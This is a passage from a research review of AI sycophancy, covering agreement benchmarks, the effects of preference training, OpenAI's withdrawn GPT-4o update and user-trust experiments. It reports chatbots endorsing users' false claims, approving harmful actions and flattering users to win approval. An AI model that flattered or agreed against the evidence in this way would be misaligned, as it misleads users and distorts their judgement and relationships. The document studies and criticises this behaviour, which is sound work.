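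In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models, each from a different family, multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, closely controlling the wording. In one condition, they added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

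These were small models with about 7 billion parameters, and some were several years old, so the figures may not apply to the chatbots people use in late 2026. The figures also overstate the effect of the user's opinion, because a model guessing at random among four options would choose the user's wrong answer a quarter of the time anyway.

Wang and colleagues also varied how the prompt presented the opinion. The models agreed with the opinion more often when it was introduced with "I believe" than with "They believe". But a user who claimed to be a professor swayed them about as much as a self-described beginner did, with differences of no more than 4.4 points in any model.

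The measured rate of sycophancy also depends on what researchers count. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases involving medical and mathematical questions, but models changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried to count only unwarranted agreement. They created 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement and labelled whether each user's claim was false, contested or impossible to verify. A judge model then marked replies that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. In a check, it matched human labels about 92% of the time. The 14 models tested included GPT-4o and newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They agreed inappropriately at rates from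 0.18% to 47.88%. The average was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

### Measuring agreement by degrees

The Pander Score covers more recent models and measures how far a reply moves towards the user's view. Botas and colleagues collected 349 factual claims, such as that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety and depression scores by more than a stated amount. For each claim, AI models wrote 32 prompts that ranged from sceptical to convinced. Two judge models then read the prompts and the replies separately, and estimated how probable each writer seemed to think the claim was. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

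logit(reply's probability) = α + β × logit(user's probability),

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. The slope β shows how far the reply moves when the user's apparent belief moves, and the Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. For example, suppose a model with a score of 28 expresses 50% confidence to an undecided user. It will express about 40% to a user who seems 20% sure and about 60% to one who seems 80% sure.

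| Model, August 2026 | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

The second column of scores covers instructions that take a claim for granted. Following such an instruction is often harmless, as when someone asks for talking points for a debate, so Botas and colleagues scored only prompts where the truth of the claim clearly mattered. In one example, a doctor says a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge.

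All 18 models they tested scored higher on instructions than in conversation. Models often build a claim into their work that they would dispute if asked about it directly, as with the manager's "slackers". They can avoid this without refusing the task. When a user requested a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Grok 4.6 repeated and endorsed the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign and corrected the number.

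The ranking of models is more reliable than the exact scores. Two AI models wrote the prompts, and every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher in conversation on one writer's prompts than on the other's. The prompts differ in wording as well as opinion, so they separate agreement from style less clearly than Wang and colleagues' single added sentence does. Every prompt is a single message in English.

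### Whether some agreement is reasonable

A user's opinion can be weak evidence, since people are sometimes right. Suppose users choose the correct answer to a four-option question 60% of the time and otherwise pick one of the three wrong answers at random. They are then 4.5 times as likely to choose B when B is correct as when A is correct. If a model is 90% confident in A and divides the rest evenly among the other options, then by Bayes' rule a user saying B should lower its confidence in A to about 81% and raise its confidence in B from about 3% to 13%. The model should move somewhat towards the user's opinion but still answer A.

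Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deference to users is one case of a generally useful tendency to revise answers in light of new information, and that researchers have put too much weight on models' supposed desire for approval. They tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions the models could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed this claim far more often when it came from a credible outside source, such as an expert, than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

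They then tested whether the models' agreement depended on who would read the answer. The prompt said either that the user would see it or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that the models agree strategically to win approval. But training may have made them tend to agree with the user regardless of who reads the answer.

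A model may also get a low sycophancy score because it resists suggestions in general, including correct ones. In a comparison where half the suggested answers were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a reliable source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was therefore less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the good advice. Instructions that discouraged sycophancy also made models less likely to accept reliable sources. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that the Pander Score has the same weakness, since a model that ignores evidence could score near zero.

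Updating probably does not explain all of the agreement. Botas and colleagues chose questions on which users were unlikely to know anything the models did not, and removed prompts that offered new evidence. Flagship models still scored between 1 and 28 in conversation. A stranger's bare opinion on a well-studied question should add little to what a model learned in training, so a score of 28 is hard to justify as a response to evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also cites work that found models move further towards users' beliefs than a Bayesian standard would justify.

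Wang and colleagues' result on expertise supports the same conclusion, since a model that weighs evidence should give more weight to a professor's opinion than to a beginner's. But that reply may apply only to older, smaller models, because the newer models Shapira and colleagues tested did respond to a source's stated reliability.

Another reply comes from Shapira and colleagues' own results, in which models followed an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when a neutral third party did. The claim was the same and neither speaker offered evidence, so this difference fits the definition of opinion sycophancy better than a raw agreement rate does. Shapira and colleagues accept that models give users' assertions too much weight. They disagree mainly about the cause, and about whether developers can correct this without making models less responsive to good evidence.

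### Conversation history and stored profiles

Most of these tests use a single message, but many chatbots keep earlier conversations or a summary of the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave models these conversations, or a profile drawn from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts from an online forum. Forum members had judged the person describing each conflict to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong, so this is a test of social sycophancy.

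| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with the user's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

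Mirroring does not explain all of this increase, since unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the user also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of their large effect. How well a model understood a user's personality made no significant difference to how readily it affirmed them.

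Jain and colleagues also tested whether models adopt a user's perspective, meaning that they frame a subject as the user would without necessarily endorsing the user's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to a student's conversations. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own political views on a four-point scale. Access to the conversations alone made no significant difference to the ratings. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it could infer nothing. A model therefore seems to need some knowledge of users to adopt their perspective, though it can affirm them while knowing almost nothing about them.

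Bhattacharjee and colleagues used another person's profile as a control. Putting the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while the control profile changed it very little. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This is better evidence that models mirror the particular user, although the users were synthetic.

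Past conversations had a smaller and less specific effect. Long personal conversations without a profile raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different user. Long exchanges about mathematics and science lowered it by 1.45 points. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the user's message.

### How preference training rewards agreement

In preference training, developers often use people's choices between replies to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. They then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Sharma and colleagues reported that people tended to prefer replies that affirmed the user, and that reward models tended to give those replies higher scores.

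Even a modest preference for agreement can have a large effect. In a common form of this training, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If agreeing replies earn Δ more reward than correcting ones, and *k* is the strength of the penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(Δ/*k*). Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 10% of the time before training, Δ is 0.5 and *k* is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, so the model then agrees about 45% of the time.

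Reward models favour agreement with the user on only some questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models on prompts in which the user expressed a mistaken view or challenged an answer. For each prompt, the researchers compared the average score of 64 replies that agreed with the user with the average score of 64 that corrected the user. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so training should strengthen sycophancy on some questions and weaken it on others.

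The human choices used to train reward models are similarly mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of these choices. In one, people preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and the gaps were often largest where the user was right. For false claims about morals or relationships, though, people in one dataset favoured validation by 23.4 points, while those in another slightly favoured the less validating reply. A model trained mostly on cases where agreement is correct may still learn to associate agreement with reward in general.

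Developers also use AI judges to score replies, and the instructions for these judges can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 attractive values selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. A small Llama model trained on rules that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% after training on rules that favoured their opposites.

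On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also reported that stored memories made the problem worse in some cases.

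OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Such a trial is unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to please its users, because their approval is also the measure of success. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

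OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. Its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to change both the training and the standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

### Whether style and agreement are separate inside models

If agreement and friendliness had a single cause inside a model, developers could not change one without the other. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement and praise share a cause. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models could answer, and recorded the models' internal activity when they agreed with a false claim, agreed with a true one, or praised the user. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activity without it from the average activity with it, which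 gives a direction in the model's internal space.

In the network's early layers, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99 on a scale where 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 of one model, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to these two stayed below 0.2 throughout. When the researchers added each direction to the model's activity while it was answering, the targeted behaviour changed strongly and the other two stayed nearly the same.

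Strengthening the direction for false agreement rarely made the model contradict users who were right, which suggests that the direction does not simply make the model say false things. The experiment also shows that a model can become more flattering without becoming more likely to endorse false claims. It does not directly test style matching, because praising someone is different from writing like them.

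Shapira and colleagues found that false agreement overlaps with the process by which models accept corrections from reliable sources. In each of two small models, they identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions of learned numbers, that contributed most to factual sycophancy, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the same weights appeared. This need not conflict with Vennemeyer and colleagues' result, because their models could already answer correctly when they agreed with a true claim and so did not have to revise an answer.

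A change of style can still affect what a model claims. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies to sound warmer while trying to preserve their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on these replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion.

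About two-thirds of that 11-point gap was present even when the user expressed no belief. Warmth training therefore seems to have made the models less accurate in general and, to a smaller extent, more willing to endorse users' mistakes. The models did about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply reduced their overall ability. Three models trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies mostly performed as well as the original models or better, which suggests the warmth caused the loss of accuracy.

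Ibrahim and colleagues defined warmth to include validating language as well as informal wording and expressions of empathy. The validating language may have taught the models to avoid contradicting people, in which case a casual tone alone might have done little harm. The warm models also used the same manner with everyone, so the experiment does not show whether a chatbot agrees more when it matches a particular user's style. To test this, researchers would need to train one model to match users' wording and another to use the wording of randomly chosen users, then give both the same false claims.

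## Whether agreement raises trust

The evidence that mirroring raises trust is stronger for agreement than for the other two kinds. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, agreement mattered much more than personality. Three larger studies of personal advice also found that people trust an approving chatbot more, but the gains were modest and nearly disappeared when the chatbot wrote like a close friend. In an experiment with factual questions, agreement reduced trust.

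### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied social sycophancy, or undue approval of users themselves, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). For example, when a user writes, "I think I did something wrong," a chatbot may reply that they did what was right for them. That reply contradicts the user's words but still approves of the user.

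The researchers first measured how common such approval was in 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and then tested how people react to it. They took these measurements between March and August 2025, so the results may not hold for the models people use in late 2026.

The models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, either in popular Reddit comments or as professional columnists. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do. The main measure was

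endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies).

A table in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives an endorsement rate of 39.1% for people and an average of 87.4% for the models, whose rates ranged from 77.2% to 94.3%. Models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, a gap of about 48 percentage points (the published article prints both 48 and 49). Cheng and colleagues write that models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated this as "49 percent more likely". Both phrases understate the difference because they present a gap in percentage points as a ratio.

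However, the endorsement rate excludes replies that took no explicit position, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. Across all replies in the same table, models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and people 12%, while models explicitly disapproved about 3% of the time and people 19%. Much of the gap therefore comes from how rarely models disapprove. Two of the smaller models approved about as often as people did, but they too almost never disapproved.

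The second test used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In one post, the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. The top commenter told them to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up. Across all the posts, models sided with the writer 51% of the time, compared with 0% for people. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers chose posts on which commenters had blamed the writer, so even an impartial judge who sometimes disagreed with the commenters would have scored above zero.

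Finally, the models responded to 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They endorsed 47% of the actions on which they took a clear position, and rates for individual models ranged from 22% to 71%. This test had no human responses for comparison.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the choice of human baseline in a letter to the journal, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). In extracts printed in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argues that top-rated comments may not reflect real social life, in which people flatter each other too, and that a less agreeable chatbot might also seem less empathetic. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that the right baseline depends on the chatbot's role. They chose people with no stake in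 the conflict because many users see chatbots as neutral outsiders, and they got similar results with paid online workers as the baseline. They accept that nobody knows how a chatbot would compare with the user's friends. Their answer seems reasonable for someone who wants an outside opinion, but less so for someone who wants comfort. The dispute is about how much approval is too much, and it doesn't affect the experiments on how people respond to approval.

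### What approval does to trust

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man tells relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. Participants then read an AI reply that said either that they had done nothing wrong or that they were in the wrong. In the second experiment, 801 people did the same, but the researchers told half of them that a person had written the reply.

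In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, and to stay polite and empathetic in both cases.

The table shows how much approval changed people's average ratings, compared with disapproval. The scales went up to 7, and every difference was statistically significant. The figures for the first two experiments come from impersonally worded replies.

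| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, AI or human source (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
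| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, the chatbot's approval raised the two kinds of trust by 8% and 9% and the intention to return by 13%. It changed people's view of their own conduct more than their view of the chatbot, making them 25% more convinced that they were right. It also made them 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those the chatbot had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had approved of.

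The main weakness of these experiments is that none of them included a neutral adviser. People who talked to the disapproving chatbot heard that their behaviour was unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever they had done. They may have rated it lower because it condemned them, in which case approval did little to build trust. The motionless interviewers in Trzmielewska and colleagues' research raised the same problem. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as approval. That is a good reason to doubt that a neutral reply would have a neutral effect, but including one would still have shown whether people trusted it less than open approval.

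The approving chatbot was realistic. When the researchers gave the same conversations to unmodified versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, these models endorsed users at rates close to the approving chatbot's and far above the disapproving one's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people would trust a chatbot less if it regularly told them they were wrong, but weaker evidence on whether they would trust it less if it gave them a balanced view.

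People did not seem to recognise approval as bias. After the live chats, 7% of those with the approving chatbot and 8% of those with the disapproving one said, unprompted, that it was objective or unbiased. In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. So users may notice that a chatbot agrees with them without concluding that it would have agreed with anyone. If so, they can trust it because it agrees with them while believing they trust it for its good judgement.

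In the second experiment, people trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, by 0.56 points for ability and 1.09 for integrity. But approval changed their judgement of the dispute by about the same amount whoever they thought had written it. If approval worked mainly by making people trust the source, it should have had less effect when it came from a less trusted source. The result counts against the claim that trust makes users easier to persuade, although the experiment did not test that claim directly.

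### Approval in a friendly voice

The first experiment also varied the style of the replies, which helps to separate the effect of agreement from that of warmth. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the voice of a close friend while keeping its content. The friendly versions opened with phrases like "Hey there", and the critical reply about the pregnancy ended with "I'm here for you" and a heart.

Friendly wording made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. It did change how much approval raised their trust. The preprint reports the effect of approval with impersonal wording and how much friendly wording changed that effect, so the effect of approval with friendly wording is the sum of the two.

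| Rating | Effect of approval, impersonal reply | Effect of approval, friendly reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Would use again | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | −0.02 |

With friendly wording, approval no longer increased trust in the chatbot's integrity. Friendliness raised ratings of the critical reply's honesty and good intentions by 0.41 points and lowered those of the approving reply by 0.22. Users may expect a friendly chatbot to praise them anyway, and so reasonably discount its praise and respect it more when it tells them an unwelcome truth.

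This result is less secure than the main effects. After the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, the friendly style significantly changed the effect of approval on only one of them, trust in integrity. The size of that change is uncertain, because the published article gives −0.57 and the preprint gives −0.63, with −0.57 listed instead for the intention to return. In a reply to Meng that Simanaitis quotes, Cheng and colleagues say that a human-like style does not account for the effects they observed. They are right, since approval raised trust even when the wording was impersonal, but their figures suggest that the size of the increase depends on the style.

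Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a related pattern. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars for an average of about six minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. They chose this topic because opinions in a preliminary survey were fairly evenly divided, with 45% positive and 40% negative.

Every version of the chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. The adapting version then gave only arguments for the user's side, while the balanced version kept presenting both. The chatbot was also either complimentary, with praise such as "That's an excellent point!", or neutral, with a professional tone and no praise. Each participant used one of the four combinations and rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale, with questions about whether it was artificial, insincere or pretending in order to please.

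| Perceived authenticity | Adapted to the user's opinion | Stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary manner | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral manner | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. This interaction was significant (p = .033) but small, with a partial eta squared of .02, or about 2% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The reported standard errors suggest that neither difference would be significant on its own, so the evidence supports only the broader finding that adapting affected the two chatbots differently.

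The participants' comments help to explain this. Twenty-six people who used the complimentary, adapting chatbot were sceptical of its constant agreement, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot had adapted in a neutral tone noticed that it agreed with him but attributed this to the quality of his arguments. In the University of Florida article *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, Sun says that people often recognise excessive flattery but find it much harder to detect a chatbot that quietly adapts its opinions. People rated the adapting chatbots as more adaptable than the balanced ones (4.58 against 4.01), but Sun and Wang do not report these ratings separately for the complimentary and neutral versions, so the study does not establish whether Sun is right.

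It is also unclear how much participants noticed the difference in manner. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth, praise and similar qualities, and the neutral ones 4.81. Each average had a standard error of 0.11, so a gap of 0.16 could easily arise by chance. That does not seem to fit the reported p-value of .012. The gap was much larger in a preliminary test of the same instructions (5.22 against 4.52).

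Sun and Wang conclude that adapting lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and raised it in the neutral one. They inferred this from a mediation analysis and did not report a comparison of average trust across the four chatbots. Mediation analysis estimates how much a feature of the chatbot affects an intermediate feeling and how strongly that feeling is associated with trust, then multiplies the two estimates. They measured three outcomes: cognitive trust (whether the chatbot seems reliable and expert), affective trust (whether it seems caring and would be missed), and the intention to use or recommend it.

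They found three such routes:

- Adapting lowered reactance, the irritation and fault-finding that people show when they feel someone is pushing them (2.09 against 2.75). This went with higher cognitive trust (an indirect effect of 0.25 points) and a stronger intention to use the chatbot (0.15). For affective trust the estimate was −0.01, with a confidence interval that included zero, although Sun and Wang count the prediction as supported for all three outcomes.
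- Compliments gave people a stronger sense of dealing with a social being (4.10 against 3.56), which went with higher scores on all three outcomes.
- Authenticity went with higher trust, so adapting had a less favourable effect through this route when the chatbot was complimentary.

A chatbot that both adapts and compliments may annoy people less and seem more sociable, which could raise trust, but it may also seem less sincere, which could lower it. The analysis does not show the net effect. People also rated their feelings and their trust in the same questionnaire, so someone who disliked the chatbot for an unrelated reason could have given it low ratings on everything. This would make a feeling look like a cause of distrust when it was not.

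Despite these problems, the two studies support each other, because in both, agreement helped a chatbot's reputation most when its manner was plain. The comparison is not exact. Sun and Wang's complimentary chatbot praised people, while the friendly replies in the other study mainly used informal, affectionate language. A balanced discussion of driverless cars is also much less threatening than a moral rebuke. But if the pattern holds, making a sycophantic chatbot less gushing could make people trust its agreement more.

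### When an agreeing chatbot loses trust

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found that people lost trust in a chatbot that agreed with them. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died, giving an initial answer and then a final one. Between the two answers, they had to use a chatbot for the first question but could choose whether to use it for the other two. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version that Carro had instructed to agree with them.

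With ordinary ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed its answer every time. With the agreeing version, 29 of 50 did. Trust ratings, taken by questionnaire before and after the task, rose for ordinary ChatGPT and fell for the agreeing version.

Carro also told half of each group the correct answer after each question, to see whether people objected to the agreement itself or only to the mistakes it caused. Trust in the agreeing chatbot fell significantly among people who learned the answers (p = .0016), but not among those who didn't (p = .26). Seeing the errors seems to have mattered, but each of these subgroups had about 25 people, so the study could have missed a smaller fall among those who weren't told the answers.

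Other evidence suggests that people distrusted the chatbot even without seeing its errors. Of those who never learned the correct answers, 16 had followed the chatbot on all three questions. Fifteen of them said that its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 explained that it tended to agree with them. By the measure of reliance, then, most of these people relied on the chatbot without trusting it. But the measure is flawed, because someone whose guess the chatbot repeats can count as following it just by keeping that guess, even if they give the chatbot no weight.

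The groups may also have differed for reasons unrelated to trust. Carro excluded 70 people, some for not following the instructions and others because the agreeing chatbot had prioritized accuracy over agreement. Exclusions for the second reason could occur only in the agreeing chatbot's group, and they removed the people that chatbot had helped most.

These results probably differ from those of Cheng and colleagues for several reasons, one of which is the task. Someone who asks when Napoleon died wants a fact they lack, so a chatbot that repeats their guess hasn't helped them. But someone who asks whether they wronged their sister-in-law has no correct answer to check the reply against, and can mistake approval for a considered judgment.

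The chatbots also agreed in different ways. Carro describes the customised chatbot's agreement as "highly exaggerated". Participants also had to enter instructions telling it to consider their beliefs, so some could work out why it kept agreeing. Many of them blamed the instructions or the customised version, and 38% said they would keep using language models under other conditions, such as standard ChatGPT. In contrast, the approving replies about the pregnancy gave reasons, such as that the man had tried to be considerate, and did not simply repeat his opinion.

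The studies also compared agreeing chatbots with different alternatives. Carro's control group had a useful assistant, while the control group in the advice experiments had a chatbot that condemned them. People could easily trust an agreeing chatbot less than the first and more than the second without having any consistent attitude to agreement.

An experiment that changed only one of these features would help. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered for May 2026 by researchers at Bocconi, Stanford and Sciences Po, has a suitable design. Participants see AI replies to multiple-choice questions, judge how likely each reply is to be correct, and rate it. The researchers vary when participants learn the correct answers, and whether the questions are about English and mathematics or political and social misconceptions. If Carro's result arose because participants could see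 the AI's errors, people should find agreement less appealing mainly when they know the answers before they rate the replies.

### More certainty, but no more knowledge

Agreement can also make people trust themselves more. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people in the first experiment answered questions about gun control before and after a conversation. Some talked to a chatbot that agreed with them, some to one that disagreed and some to one without special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

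Short conversations with an agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards. They considered the agreeing chatbot's replies better and were more willing to use it again. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that disagreeing chatbots reduced people's enjoyment and intention to return, so people may prefer agreeing chatbots partly because they dislike disagreement.

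In Sun and Wang's experiment, by contrast, attitudes to driverless cars did not change significantly overall. Among people who started with a positive or negative view, those who used the adapting chatbots kept or strengthened it more often than those who used the balanced ones. The rates were 73% against 57% when the chatbot's manner was neutral, and 68% against 60% when it was complimentary. The researchers did not test whether these differences were significant. The average change they reported was slightly smaller for the adapting chatbots (0.40 and 0.34 points) than for the balanced ones (0.45).

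In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths suggest that such certainty can arise when users assume a chatbot draws its examples from the world at large, though it is really choosing examples that fit what they said. Users need not be vain or biased for this to happen.

Suppose a user is trying to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers and thinks "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. Suppose also that 100 sequences fit the broad rule and only 10 of those fit the narrow one. The user suggests the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. This sequence would have a 1 in 10 chance of appearing if the narrow rule were true, but a 1 in 100 chance under the broad rule. By Bayes' rule, the user's confidence in the narrow rule should rise from 50% to about 91%, and a second such example would raise it to 99%.

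The user's calculation is correct, but the chatbot chose the example because of what the user had said, so it carries no information about which rule is true. Batista and Griffiths express this as

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

Here *h* is a possible rule, d₀ is the evidence the user started with, and d₁ is the chatbot's example. The equation means that, averaged over many users, belief in each rule stays where it was. In the example, half the users suggest the narrow rule, and their confidence in it rises to 91%. The other half suggest the broad rule and get random even numbers. Nine times in ten these numbers rule out the narrow rule, and otherwise they raise confidence in it to 91%. Average belief in the narrow rule is therefore 0.5 × 91% + 0.5 × 0.1 × 91%, or 50%. Individual users become more certain, but as a group they are no closer to the truth.

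Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule for three-number sequences with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the real rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, people suggested a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The chatbot's instructions determined how it chose the next sequence.

| Chatbot's next sequence | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
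|---|---|---|
| Fitted the user's suggested rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Contradicted the user's suggested rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's ideas. Its users were about a fifth as likely to find the rule as those who saw random even numbers, yet they grew more confident. Another group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, which was not the lowest rate, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than praise.

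Some of these comparisons are uncertain. The difference in how often people found the rule after seeing confirming rather than contradicting sequences was not statistically significant. More people also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating when the sequences were random (16.1%) than when they were confirming (1.8%). The task was abstract and its outcome had no consequences, whereas people often have firm views and strong feelings about politics or their families. The unmodified chatbot's responses might also have come from misinterpreting a suggested rule as a request for another example, rather than from sycophancy.

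Batista and Griffiths did not ask how much people trusted the chatbot, but their explanation depends on a narrow kind of trust. Users must accept the examples as fair evidence, though they need not like the chatbot or think it cares about them. An assistant that sounds neutral but supplies one-sided facts could therefore make people very certain without doing anything they would recognise as flattery.

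### Reliance and repeated use

Most of this research measures what people say about a chatbot, not what they do with it, so the finding that agreement increases reliance rests almost entirely on stated intentions. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to use the chatbot again, and Sun and Wang asked whether they intended to, but neither team gave them a chance to do so. Only Carro recorded whether people followed the chatbot's answers, and that measure had the flaw described above.

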